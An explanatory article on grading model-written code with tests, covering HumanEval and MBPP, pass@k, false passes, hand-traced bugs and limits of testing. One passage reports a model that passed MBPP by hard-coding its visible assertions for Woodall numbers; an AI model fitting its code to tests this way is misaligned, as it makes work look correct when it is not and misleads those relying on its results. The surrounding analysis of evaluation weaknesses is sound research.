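# Test-based evaluation of model-written code: how wrong programs pass their examples and unit tests

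## How tests grade a program written by a model

Language models write programs from descriptions in ordinary language. To measure how well a model does this, researchers give it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of programming tasks, and run each program it returns on a few inputs whose correct outputs they already know. If every output matches, the task counts as solved. The method takes few resources, does not require anyone to read the code, and works the same way for every model. However, a function may have to handle infinitely many inputs, and the benchmark tests perhaps eight. A program with an indexing error or a forgotten case can return the right output for all eight and still fail on others. Benchmarks therefore accept some wrong programs, and they also reject some correct ones for other reasons.

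### One task, from prompt to verdict

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks from the company OpenAI on which much later work rests. The dataset card from OpenAI lists five fields for each task: an identifier, a prompt, a reference solution, the tests, and the name of the function to test. Task 35 is short enough to show whole, from the copy on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. The model receives only the prompt, set out here part by part:

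| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Signature | `def max_element(l: list):` |
| Task in words | `Return maximum element in the list.` |
| First example | `>>> max_element([1, 2, 3])`, and on the next line `3` |
| Second example | `>>> max_element([5, 3, -5, 2, -3, 3, 9, 0, 123, 1, -10])`, and on the next line `123` |

The signature fixes the function's name and its argument. Everything after it stands between triple quotation marks and makes up the docstring, the description that Python programmers put at the top of a function. Each line that begins with `>>>`, together with the line below it, is a docstring example: an input with its expected output, visible to the model. The model has to supply the rest of the function. The benchmark also holds a reference solution, the program its makers treat as correct:

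```python
    m = l[0]
    for e in l:
        if e > m:
            m = e
    return m
```

The hidden tests come last, and the model does not see them. Here they are the whole test suite, meaning all the tests that grade this task. A function named `check` contains two assertions, which are statements that must be true. In both, `candidate` stands for the model's program. The first assertion is `assert candidate([1, 2, 3]) == 3`. The second uses the longer list from the docstring, with 123 changed to 124, and requires the answer 124.

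Suppose a model completes the function with one line, `return sorted(l)[-1]`, which sorts the list and returns its last element. OpenAI's grading code joins the prompt, the model's completion, the tests, and a final line, `check(max_element)`, into a single program and runs it under a time limit. The program defines `max_element` and `check`, and the final line passes `max_element` to `check` as the argument `candidate`. After sorting, the first list ends in 3 and the second in 124, so both assertions hold. The program finishes without an error, and the grader records "passed".

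If either assertion had been false, Python would have raised an error and the grader would have recorded "failed". It also records "failed" for any other crash, and "timed out" for a program that runs too long. The grader doesn't use the reference solution in this run, because the expected outputs are written into the tests as plain numbers. Nobody has read the program before it runs, so OpenAI's *human-eval*, the public version of the grader, comes with the line that executes the code disabled. This is meant to make users first read a warning to work inside a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the machine.

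### Printed text and asserted values

Docstring examples imitate a session at Python's interactive prompt, where a programmer types an expression after `>>>` and Python prints the result underneath. Python includes a module, *doctest*, that can check these examples. It searches docstrings for them, runs the code after each `>>>`, and compares the output with the text the author put below. In one example from the documentation, a file has 120 written under `factorial(6)`, and doctest runs the call and reports that it expected 120 and got 720.

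Doctest compares the expected and actual output as strings, so an extra space or a different last digit in a decimal fraction makes an example fail. An example that prints a set can fail because Python does not guarantee the order in which it prints the elements. By default, doctest does accept `True` where the expected output is `1`, and programmers can turn on options that treat all runs of whitespace as equal or let three dots stand for any text.

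A unit test is code that calls one part of a program, here a single function, and checks the result. In Python it usually uses `assert`, a statement that raises an error if a condition is false. The condition compares values regardless of how they print. Suppose the model had written `return float(sorted(l)[-1])`. For the list `[1, 2, 3]`, Python would print `3.0`, so doctest would reject the first docstring example. The assertion `== 3` would still hold because 3.0 and 3 are equal, and the program would pass HumanEval. Assertions can also allow a margin of error. Task 2 asks for the decimal part of a number, and for the input 1.33 its test accepts anything within a millionth of 0.33.

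HumanEval's grader does not run the examples in the docstring, which has no effect when the combined program runs. Doctest could not always use the docstring either. Chen and colleagues print one prompt with examples written as `solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) ==> 12`, which doctest does not recognise, and another with no examples.

The examples are part of the specification, and a model might need them to understand the task. In Task 26, most programmers would expect a function named `remove_duplicates` to keep one copy of each element, but the example turns `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` into `[1, 3, 4]`, removing both 2s. Passing an example is poor evidence that a program is correct, because the model has seen the answer and can write it into the program instead of computing it. Hidden tests are supposed to catch this by trying inputs the model has not seen.

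HumanEval's hidden tests vary in how much they repeat the docstring examples. In task 35, the first hidden test repeats one example and the second changes 123 to 124 in another. Task 34 has one hidden test, which is the docstring example. Task 36, which counts occurrences of the digit 7, repeats its three examples and adds five larger inputs, the largest being 100,000. In task 33, the first two assertions compare the candidate's output with the output of `sort_third`, but in the combined program `sort_third` is the candidate. Those assertions therefore compare the function's output with itself and will accept nearly any program that returns a list.

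### Why graders run the code

Before 2021, most evaluations compared the generated program's text with that of a reference solution. A common measure was BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2024) explain in *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* that BLEU computes the share of short word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the reference, combines the shares for sequences of different lengths, and lowers the score of texts that are too short. A later variant, CodeBLEU, weights some kinds of token more than others and also compares the two programs' syntax trees and data flow.

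For `max_element`, the completion `return sorted(l)[-1]` is correct but has almost no text in common with the reference solution. Changing the `>` in the reference solution to `<` alters a single character but makes the program return the minimum. Chen and colleagues found the same problem when they computed BLEU scores for programs from Codex, OpenAI's code model of the time. On the four randomly chosen tasks they plotted, the scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) found little correlation between a task's average BLEU score and the share of programs that solved it. One reason they give is that renaming variables changes the text but not the behaviour.

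Both comparisons counted a program as right if it passed its tests, so they show that BLEU is a poor guide to passing but leave open how well passing indicates correctness. Chen and colleagues defend the use of tests on the grounds that human developers judge code by running unit tests, and that some teams write the tests before the program. Researchers who translated between programming languages, or from pseudocode to code, had already switched to judging output by running it.

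A program that passes only some of its tests can receive partial credit or none. Paul and colleagues describe two scores: whether a program passes every test, and the share of tests it passes. APPS, a benchmark of competition problems, also reported the share because so few programs at the time passed every test. Chen and colleagues counted only programs that passed every test, and this became the usual rule.

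### HumanEval and MBPP

HumanEval has 164 tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. Its makers wrote the tasks by hand because they had trained Codex on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which includes many solutions to well-known exercises. For example, more than ten public repositories held answers to problems from the competition site Codeforces.

Austin and colleagues at Google released MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, the same year. They asked crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python to write a short problem statement, a function that solves it, and three assertions that check the function. The dataset has 974 tasks, and the reference solutions average 6.8 lines. The researchers later found that some statements were ambiguous and some tests didn't match the statements, and they edited and checked 426 of the tasks by hand.

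In MBPP's original set-up, the prompt gives the problem statement, tells the model that its code should satisfy "these tests", and prints the three assertions that later grade the program. Austin and colleagues describe a program that passed by fitting those assertions. The task was to check whether a number is a Woodall number, one of the sequence 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on. The assertions cover 383, which is a Woodall number, and 254 and 200, which are not. The model wrote a function that returns true for 383 and false for everything else. They judged such cases rare, partly because the model solved only three more problems with all three assertions in the prompt than with one. That is fair evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how often three tests miss ordinary mistakes.

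In 2021, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per task, and Google's largest model solved 59.6% of MBPP's 500 test problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 80 programs passed. By 2025, models had nearly solved HumanEval. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a benchmark that saturated rapidly, with the top systems at almost identical scores. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 failed 2 of the 164 tasks and the runner-up, Qwen3-Coder, failed 7, so a handful of grading errors could change their order.

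### The chance that one of k programs passes

A model that picks its words partly at random writes a different program each time, and a single attempt is a noisy measure of what it can do. Chen and colleagues therefore report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* generated programs passes the test suite. Drawing exactly *k* programs per task and noting whether any passed would give an estimate that jumps about from run to run. They instead generate a larger number *n*, count the *c* programs that pass, and compute for each task

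$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. The lower binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose *k* programs out of *n*, and the upper one counts the ways to choose *k* from the *n* − *c* that failed. Dividing the upper by the lower gives the chance that *k* programs chosen at random all failed.

Take *n* = 10 and *c* = 3. For *k* = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.3, the share of programs that passed. For *k* = 5 there are 252 ways to choose five programs and 21 ways to choose five failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917. Treating 0.3 as the true chance of success and computing 1 − 0.7⁵ gives a lower figure, 0.832. Chen and colleagues show that this second method is biased. Its estimates are too low on average because (1 − *p*)⁵ is a convex function of *p*, so chance errors in the estimate of *p* raise the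 average of (1 − *p*)⁵.

Chen and colleagues generated *n* = 200 programs for each of 164 tasks, or 32,800 in total. Many evaluations generate only one per task. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), for instance, does this with the model's randomness turned off, so pass@1 is the share of tasks solved. The full estimator is also used for work other than writing small functions. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies it to AI agents that carry out 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each, and its results show how lenient the measure is at large *k*. The model Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks, but scored 17.60% on a companion measure that estimates the chance of succeeding on all 20 attempts.

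In all these formulas, *c* counts the programs that pass the tests, some of which may be wrong. If only one of the three passing programs in the small example is correct, the true figures are 0.1 for one attempt and 0.5 for five, instead of the reported 0.3 and 0.917.

### Two kinds of error and two denominators

A false pass is a wrong program that passes the whole test suite. This can happen with `max_element`. A program that uses 0 as its initial maximum, instead of the first element as in the reference solution, gives the right answer on both docstring examples and both hidden tests, but returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. A false rejection is a correct program that fails the test suite. This can happen when the description leaves a detail open but the tests accept only one choice, as Chen and colleagues noticed when they collected training problems, or when the reference solution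 used to produce the expected outputs is wrong. OpenAI also warns that correct programs may fail when the computer that grades them runs short of memory.

Two numbers describe how common false passes are. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, and the wrong share of passes is the share of passing programs that are wrong. Authors use "false positive rate" for both, although in statistics that term means only the first, and the second is called the false discovery rate. Some don't specify which they mean. For example, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* says that HumanEval+, an extension of HumanEval with many more tests, has a lower "false-positive rate", but doesn't give the denominator.

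The two can differ widely. For example, two models might each write 1,000 programs, all graded by one test suite that accepts every correct program and a tenth of the wrong ones.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong programs | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 10 | 90 |
| All programs that pass | 910 | 190 |
| False-pass rate | 10% | 10% |
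| Wrong share of passes | 1.1% | 47.4% |

If *q* is the share of programs that are correct, *f* the false-pass rate and *r* the share of correct programs that the suite rejects, then the wrong share of passes is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,f}{(1-q)\,f + q\,(1-r)}$$

The false-pass rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass, depends on the tests and the kinds of mistakes the model makes. The share of passing programs that are wrong also depends on how often the model writes a correct program.

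A small check that Austin and colleagues ran on MBPP shows how the wrong share of passes differs from the false-pass rate. They wrote extra, deliberately awkward tests for 50 problems. The model had produced a program that passed the original three tests on 33 of the problems, and one that also passed the extra tests on 29. They divided the difference of 4 by 33 and concluded that roughly 12% of what they had counted as solutions would fail. This is the wrong share of passes, counted by problem. Dividing the same 4 by the 21 problems on which no program passed both sets of tests gives 19%, which corresponds to a false-pass rate. Both figures are rough, because 50 problems are few and the extra tests may also have missed errors. The choice of denominator matters more as models improve. When nearly every program is correct, the wrong share of passes is small however weak the tests are, so a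 low figure for a recent model doesn't show that the test suite would catch a wrong program.

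## Wrong programs that pass their examples, traced line by line

A false pass occurs when a program has a fault that doesn't change its output on any of the test inputs. The easiest way to see how this happens is to trace a short program by hand, noting the value of each variable after each step.

### A loop that stops one element early

The function below is a constructed example, not the work of a model. It should return the largest number in a list.

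```python
def largest(lst):
    best = lst[0]
    ordered = sorted(lst)
    for i in range(1, len(lst) - 1):
        if lst[i] > best:
            best = lst[i]
    return best
```

Python numbers the elements of a list from 0, so a list of three has the indices 0, 1 and 2. The loop can start at 1 because `best` already holds element 0, but it ends one index too early. `range(a, b)` stops before `b`, so `range(1, len(lst))` would end at the last index, and subtracting 1 from the length drops that index. For a list of three, the loop runs over `range(1, 2)`, which contains only 1, so it never reads the last element.

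| Input | `best` at the start | What the loop does | Returned | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[3, 9, 4]` | 3 | reads 9, sets `best` to 9 | 9 | 9 |
| `[7, 2, 5]` | 7 | reads 2, changes nothing | 7 | 7 |
| `[1, 2, 3]` | 1 | reads 2, sets `best` to 2 | 2 | 3 |

The two lists it passes look like a reasonable choice of tests because the maximum is in the middle of one and at the start of the other. If a docstring gave them as examples and the hidden tests repeated them, as some of HumanEval's do, the grader would record a false pass. The function is wrong only when the last element is larger than all the others, as it is in a third of the orderings of three different numbers. Adding a hundred more lists would not expose the bug if none of them ended with its maximum.

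HumanEval's tests for `max_element` would reject `largest`, because one of them uses the list `[1, 2, 3]`. The same tests accept a program that starts its running maximum at 0 and so fails when every number is negative, because their author happened not to include such a list.

### One example out of three

HumanEval's task 121 asks for the sum of the odd elements in even positions, counting from 0. Chen and colleagues print the task's three docstring examples next to a correct Codex solution that checks every index. Suppose a program makes the same mistake as `largest` and loops over `range(0, len(lst) - 1)`.

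| Docstring example | Indices read | Elements added | Returned | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[5, 8, 7, 1]` | 0, 1, 2 | 5 and 7 | 12 | 12 |
| `[3, 3, 3, 3, 3]` | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 9 |
| `[30, 13, 24, 321]` | 0, 1, 2 | none | 0 | 0 |

The program passes two of the three examples. Both are lists of four, whose last element has index 3. A correct program ignores elements at odd indexes, so skipping this one doesn't change the result. The same is true of every list of even length, and testing more of them would not expose the error. Only a list with an odd length and an odd last element can expose it. Of the three examples, only the list of five 3s meets both conditions.

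An indexing error at the start of the loop is much easier to notice than one at the end. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, print a wrong answer that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, gave to this task. Its loop starts at index 1 and moves in steps of two, so it reads only the odd positions. On the three examples it returns 1, 6 and 334 instead of 12, 9 and 0, so any one of them exposes the error. Starting at the wrong index shifts every position the program reads, while stopping early skips only one element, which often does not affect the result.

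### A sorted list that loses its order

HumanEval's task 58 is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a wrong ChatGPT solution that passed all the original tests. The program collects the common elements and sorts them. Its return statement then converts the sorted list to a set, which removes duplicates but does not preserve order, and converts the set back to a list.

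This passes because of how the standard version of Python stores a set. A small set has eight slots, and a whole number *n* goes into the slot given by the remainder of *n* divided by 8, if that slot is free. Python reads the slots from first to last, so the numbers 0 to 7 come out in ascending order, although the language does not guarantee any order. The number 8 goes into slot 0, so it comes out first.

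| First list | Second list | After sorting | After the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[4, 3, 2, 8]` | `[]` | `[]` | `[]` |
| `[5, 3, 2, 8]` | `[3, 2]` | `[2, 3]` | `[2, 3]` |
| `[4, 3, 2, 8]` | `[3, 2, 4]` | `[2, 3, 4]` | `[2, 3, 4]` |
| `[6, 8, 1]` | `[6, 8, 1]` | `[1, 6, 8]` | `[8, 1, 6]` |

The first three rows are HumanEval inputs, and the last is an input that Liu and colleagues added. In all three HumanEval inputs, 8 is in the first list but not the second, so it is never a common element. Adding 8 to the second list in the second row would have made the program return `[8, 2, 3]` and fail. The fault is also hard to see by reading, because the program sorts the list, as the task asks, and then undoes the sorting on the next line.

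### Unhandled cases

Other wrong programs pass because the tests leave out a whole class of inputs that the programs handle wrongly. In HumanEval's task 44, a function has to write a number *x* in another base. GPT-3.5's program repeatedly divides *x* by the base and puts each remainder in front of the result, continuing `while x > 0`. For 8 in base 3, the first remainder is 2 and *x* becomes 2. The second remainder is also 2 and *x* becomes 0, so the loop ends with "22", which is correct. For *x* = 0, the condition is false from the start, so the loop never runs and the function returns an empty string instead of "0". HumanEval has no test with 0, and Wang and colleagues found the error when they checked passing programs by hand.

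Starting values cause similar problems. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2024) shows a model-written program that should return the list with the highest sum from a list of lists. It starts with the highest sum set to 0 and no list chosen. The example in the task has four lists with the sums 6, 15, 33 and 24, and the program correctly returns the third. If every sum is negative, as in `[[-1, -2], [-5]]`, no sum exceeds 0 and the program returns `None`. The model made the same mistake as the hypothetical one for `max_element` in the last section.

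A program can also work only for inputs of the same size as the example in its prompt. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which a function receives the corners of a polygon and returns each corner together with its two neighbours. The docstring's example has four corners, A to D. Codex wrote out four groups of three with fixed indices, which is correct for any shape with four corners. Given a triangle, the program tries to read a fourth corner and crashes. Given a pentagon, it returns four groups instead of five, and the last of them is wrong. It would pass any test suite that contained only quadrilaterals.

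### Four off-by-one errors

There are four ways for a loop over an array to be off by one. *Synthetic Students* (MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues, 2024) takes these four from an earlier analysis of more than 22,000 C programs written by 900 students, which also counted how often each mistake occurred. The mistakes have different effects in Python than in C.

| Mistake | Share among students, in C | Effect in Python |
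|---|---|---|
| Missing the first element | 20.94% | silent |
| Missing the last element | 7.51% | silent |
| Reading index −1, before the start | 6.90% | silent, reads the last element |
| Reading the index equal to the length, past the end | 64.65% | raises an error, except in a slice |

A silent error changes at most the output, so a test catches it only with an input that produces the wrong output. When Python raises an error, the program stops, so any test that reaches the faulty line fails. The students' most frequent mistake is therefore the easiest to detect in Python. These shares describe students' mistakes, and the shares for a model could be quite different.

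Index −1 raises no error in Python because negative indices count from the end of the list. Programmers use this on purpose, and Codex's polygon program does so to find the neighbour of the first corner. But a program that reaches −1 by mistake can return a wrong answer. In a constructed example, a function should count how often an element equals the one before it, but it compares `lst[i]` with `lst[i-1]` for every index starting at 0. Its first comparison is therefore between the first element and the last. On `[1, 2, 2]` these differ, and the function correctly returns 1. On `[2, 1, 2]` they are equal, and it returns 1 instead of 0.

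Python raises no error when a slice, which copies part of a list, runs past the end of the list. On a list of three, `lst[3]` raises an error, but `lst[2:5]` returns a list containing only the last element. Suppose a function should find the largest sum of three neighbouring elements, and it computes `sum(lst[i:i+3])` for every index, including the last two, where the slice has fewer than three elements. On `[1, 2, 3, 4]` those two short slices add up to 7 and 4, and the function correctly returns 9. If no number is negative, a short slice can't add up to more than the last full one. On `[1, -4, 2, 5]` the correct answer is 3, but the function returns 7, the sum of 2 and 5.

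In C and C++, even reading or writing past the end of a table can go unnoticed, because these languages do not normally check the index. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AtCoder, a Japanese programming competition site. A contestant's C++ program reserves a table of *n* entries and writes to entry *k* + 1, counting from 0. If *k* is *n* − 1, it writes just past the end. The program passed the site's official tests but crashed when the researchers ran it with *n* = 3 and *k* = 2.

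### Steps that have no effect, cost time or do harm

The function `largest` also sorts the list and stores the result as `ordered`, but never uses it. Deleting that line would not change the return value for any list of numbers. Output tests compare return values, so even a stronger suite of them could not detect the unnecessary sort.

Harmless redundancy of this kind also occurs in carefully written code. Chen and colleagues print a HumanEval prompt in which a function splits a string into groups of three characters and uses `min` to keep the end of each slice within the string. Python would shorten the last slice anyway, so the function would do the same without `min`.

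Some unneeded work slows a program noticeably. `sorted(l)[-1]` finds the maximum correctly but sorts the whole list when one pass would be enough. A program that tests whether *n* is prime by trying every divisor up to *n* gives the same answer as one that stops at the square root. Output tests can reveal the difference only through a time limit. On inputs as small as HumanEval's, the delay is rarely long enough to matter, but competition sites set limits that reject many correct but slow programs.

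An extra step can also make a program do something other than what the task asked. Tambon and colleagues describe a task that asked Codex to list a command-line program's option flags, separated by spaces. The last line of Codex's answer also sorts the flags, which the task didn't ask for. Python's standard parser adds the flag `-h` automatically. If the programmer adds `-v`, the result is `-h -v` with or without sorting, so a test would pass. If the programmer adds `-a` instead, the program returns `-a -h` when the expected answer is `-h -a`. Unlike the call to `sorted` in `largest`, this one can change the output, so a well-chosen test can catch it.

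Other odd steps don't change the output but are still worth checking. Tambon and colleagues call redundant conditions and unnecessary type conversions "silly mistakes". Their example is an `if` and an `else` that contain the same instructions. Either the condition is unnecessary or one of the branches should have been different, and only the task description can show which. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), who built a tool that finds unused and unreachable code, warn in *DCE-LLM* that such code can obscure logical errors. Someone skimming `largest` might see the call to `sorted`, assume that the answer comes from the sorted list, and never check where the loop ends.

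*Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* (2025) measured how common redundant steps are. Three small open models, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma, each wrote one program for every HumanEval task, 492 in total. Two people labelled the programs by hand, using comments from a larger model as a starting point, and could give a program several labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of programs |
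|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary steps | instructions that contribute nothing to the output | 2.44% |
| Redundant steps | a needed instruction that the program repeats | 5.28% |
| Unnecessary `else` | an `else` after a branch that has already returned or left the loop | 17.48% |
| Sub-optimal time complexity | a faster algorithm exists | 18.5% |

Truly useless steps like the one in `largest` were rare, with 12 cases in 492 programs. The common forms of redundancy were a matter of style or speed, and they were a poor sign of flawed logic. Of the programs with labels in the group that includes the unnecessary `else` and duplicated code, 58% also had a flaw in their logic, compared with 68.5% of the whole sample. This may be partly because some of the worst programs contained only comments or an empty statement, so they had little code that could be redundant. The models had about seven billion parameters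 each and often failed at simple tasks, so the shares may be quite different for 2026 models.

### What the bug taxonomies counted

The examples so far show that tests can miss certain faults, but not how common each kind is. In 2024, three groups published taxonomies of the errors in model-written code, which they built by examining wrong programs by hand and sorting them by cause.

Wang and colleagues spent about 328 hours examining 557 wrong HumanEval programs from six models. Most of the programs ran without any compilation error, and most of the faults involved several lines. Of the 557, 538 had failed the tests. The other 19 had passed every test, and the researchers found the errors by checking the programs by hand. One of the 19 is the base conversion that fails on 0. These 19 make up 3.4% of the wrong programs, which is the false-pass rate, and a little over 4% of all the programs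 that passed. Both figures are minimums, since a check by hand can miss errors too.

Dou and colleagues classified 5,072 bugs from seven models on HumanEval+, MBPP+ (which extends MBPP with more tests in the same way), and a cleaned selection of APPS problems. Of GPT-4's programs for HumanEval+, 0.6% had a syntax error, 0.6% crashed or ran too long, and 13.4% ran to the end but gave a wrong answer. Nearly all of its failures were therefore silent, and a grader could detect them only with an input that triggered the wrong answer. The largest category of bugs was errors of understanding and logic. On HumanEval+, 54.4% of these were missing checks for unusual cases, such as an empty list.

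Tambon and colleagues drew 333 programs from 1,997 that had failed the tests of CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from real open-source projects. Of the labels they assigned to the errors, 15.27% were for missing unusual cases. The share was 5.58% for CodeGen, a weaker model, and 23.53% for Codex, the strongest of the three. CodeGen more often misread the task or produced code with syntax errors. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but it is plausible that as models make fewer crude mistakes, a larger share of their remaining errors appear on only a few inputs.

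Apart from Wang and colleagues' 19 programs, these taxonomies cover only errors that tests caught, so they don't show which errors tests miss. They probably also make the kinds of error that tests often miss look rarer than they are. A program that fails only on an empty list counts as correct, and is left out of the taxonomy, unless some test uses an empty list. The 54.4% for unusual cases comes from HumanEval+, and some of those programs would have passed the original HumanEval's tests.

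Later overviews have the same gap. The survey *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) cites an analysis of 4,066 ChatGPT programs in which illegal indices and mismatched types were the most common semantic errors. Both errors usually stop a program with an error message, which makes them easy to count. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) has a category for faults in the tests, including assertions that let wrong code pass, but found that category in only 9% of the studies it reviewed.

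The largest successor study, *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), sorted 86,726 programs in C, C++, Java and Rust that had failed to compile or had crashed. It deliberately excluded programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, because classifying these requires a judgement about what the program was meant to do, whereas a compiler error or a crash comes with a message. Visible errors can disappear quickly from one model to another. In C++, for example, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 produced 2,486 programs that did not compile, while the newer and larger GPT-oss produced 102.

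In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three models to reproduce 212 small changes to open-source C projects. They ran the projects' own test suites where they could, then inspected every result by hand, tracing it with inputs that trigger the original bug. In the seven projects with test suites, 124 of GPT-4o's patches passed, but the inspectors judged only 60 of its patches to those projects correct, so at least 64 wrong patches passed. The wrong patches included fixes that repaired only one of several places and patches that changed nothing. An empty patch leaves the program as it was, so it passes any test suite that has no test for the bug, and many of the original changes had come without such a test.

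Xie and colleagues offer the only taxonomy made up entirely of false passes. It covers 589 C++ programs, written by people rather than models, that AtCoder's official tests had accepted but that were wrong on other permitted inputs.

| Type of error | Programs |
|---|---|
| Missing special case | 97 |
| Wrong greedy strategy | 73 |
| Off by one | 64 |
| Integer overflow | 62 |
| Array index out of bounds | 55 |
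| Boundary of a range | 55 |
| All others | 183 |

Missing cases and errors at the edges of arrays and ranges account for 271 of the 589, or 46%, which fits the faults traced above. One program looks for repeated pieces of text and handles the first row of its table in a separate loop, where it never updates the maximum. For the text "aa" it answers 0 instead of 1, because the only repetition is in that first row. Integer overflow would be rarer in Python, whose whole numbers can grow without limit. The types are only a rough guide, because a language model assigned them, and when a different model relabelled a sample of 60, the two agreed on 43.3%.

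## What a finite set of tests can show

One failed test proves a program wrong if the task permits the input and the expected output is correct. But when a task has infinitely many inputs, passing tests can't prove a program right. However large the test suite, a program could pass it by storing every tested input in a table with its expected output and returning 0 for anything else. The Woodall function that recognised only 383 worked much like this.

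Tests also cover only what their author thought to check. Paul and colleagues point out that fixed tests can reveal when a program fails to do something it should, but not when it does something extra, such as running malicious code.

### When passing would amount to proof

A finite set of inputs can be too large to test in full. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives the example of a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. At some tens of microseconds each, multiplying all 2⁵⁴ pairs would take more than 10,000 years. Any practical sample is a negligible fraction of these pairs and may leave out whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never "show their absence", and that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the program's internal structure.

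The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception for functions with few enough possible inputs to try them all. A function that takes one byte, for example, has 256 possible inputs. Hardly any benchmark tasks can be tested this way, since most take lists, strings or unbounded numbers.

Goodenough and Gerhart, in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), worked out when a set of tests can prove a program correct without covering every possible input. Their conditions apply to a test criterion, a rule for deciding whether a set of tests is thorough enough. Zhu, Hall and May summarise the two conditions in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997). A criterion is reliable if a program that passes one test set meeting the criterion also passes every other. It is valid if, for every error in a program, some test set meeting the criterion reveals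 it. If a criterion is both reliable and valid, a program that passes one test set meeting it must be correct, because the program would also pass all the others, and at least one of them would have revealed any error.

The function `largest` from the last section, which never reads the last element of a list, shows how a criterion can fail either condition. The criterion "any two lists of three different numbers" is valid for this function, because one of the lists could be `[1, 2, 3]`, on which the function fails. It is not reliable, because the function passes on `[3, 9, 4]` and `[7, 2, 5]`. The criterion "two lists whose maximum is not at the end" is reliable but not valid, because the function passes every such test set. Requiring a list of different numbers that ends with its maximum would meet both conditions for this function, but only someone who already suspected the fault would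 choose that rule. Zhu and colleagues cite a 1976 result by Howden that no computable criterion meets both conditions in general. Researchers then turned from ideal criteria to practical approximations.

### The chance of missing a fault

Tests can't guarantee correctness, so it matters how likely they are to expose a fault. Suppose each test of `largest` is a list of five different numbers in random order. The maximum is equally likely to be in any position, and the function is wrong only when the maximum is last. One test therefore has a 1/5 chance of catching the bug, and *n* independent tests have a (4/5)ⁿ chance of all missing it.

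| Number of tests | Lists of 2 | Lists of 5 | Lists of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

MBPP has three tests per task, and HumanEval averages slightly more than seven. Lists of 50 are much weaker tests for this fault than lists of two, because the maximum of a long list is rarely at the end.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Tests by one author often share a blind spot, like the three HumanEval inputs for task 58 that all had an 8 in the first list and none in the second. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, give an approximate formula for how much such overlap costs. If the tests' chances of detecting an error have an average correlation of *ρ*, then *n* tests are worth about

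$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.1, 20 lists of five numbers are worth about 7, and the chance of missing the bug rises from 0.01 to 0.21. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*ρ*, which is 10 here, so the chance of catching the bug levels off at about 89%.

Ma and colleagues checked this prediction on 1,840 competition problems, using an average of 37 wrong programs per problem that people had submitted. They had language models generate random inputs and computed the expected outputs with a correct program. The share of wrong programs that the tests detected did level off below 100%.

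Extra tests can also add little even when they are independent, because some wrong programs fail on far fewer inputs than others. With independent random inputs, the chance of missing a given wrong program falls towards zero as tests are added, as long as the generator can produce an input on which the program fails. But it falls slowly for programs that rarely fail. If half of the wrong programs fail on a fifth of all inputs and the other half on one in 10,000, then 20 random tests catch about 50% of them and 1,000 tests catch only 55%. Catching the rest requires different kinds of input, which someone has to choose deliberately.

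### What a run of passes says about the failure rate

Testers usually don't know how often a program fails and have to estimate it from the test results. A program that fails on a share *u* of inputs passes *m* independent random tests with probability (1 − *u*)ᵐ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *u* gives approximately 3/*m*. If all *m* tests pass, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the program fails on at most about 3/*m* of inputs. For 1,000 passes, the bound is about 0.3%. The approximation is poor for small *m*, but even the exact bound after seven passes is 35%.

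*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a case where this kind of reasoning was appropriate. The software had to shut down a nuclear reactor safely and could fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 4,603 demands without a failure, or 6,636 with one. The parties agreed that the power company's simulator produced demands statistically representative of real operation, and that they could tell correctly whether the software had handled each one.

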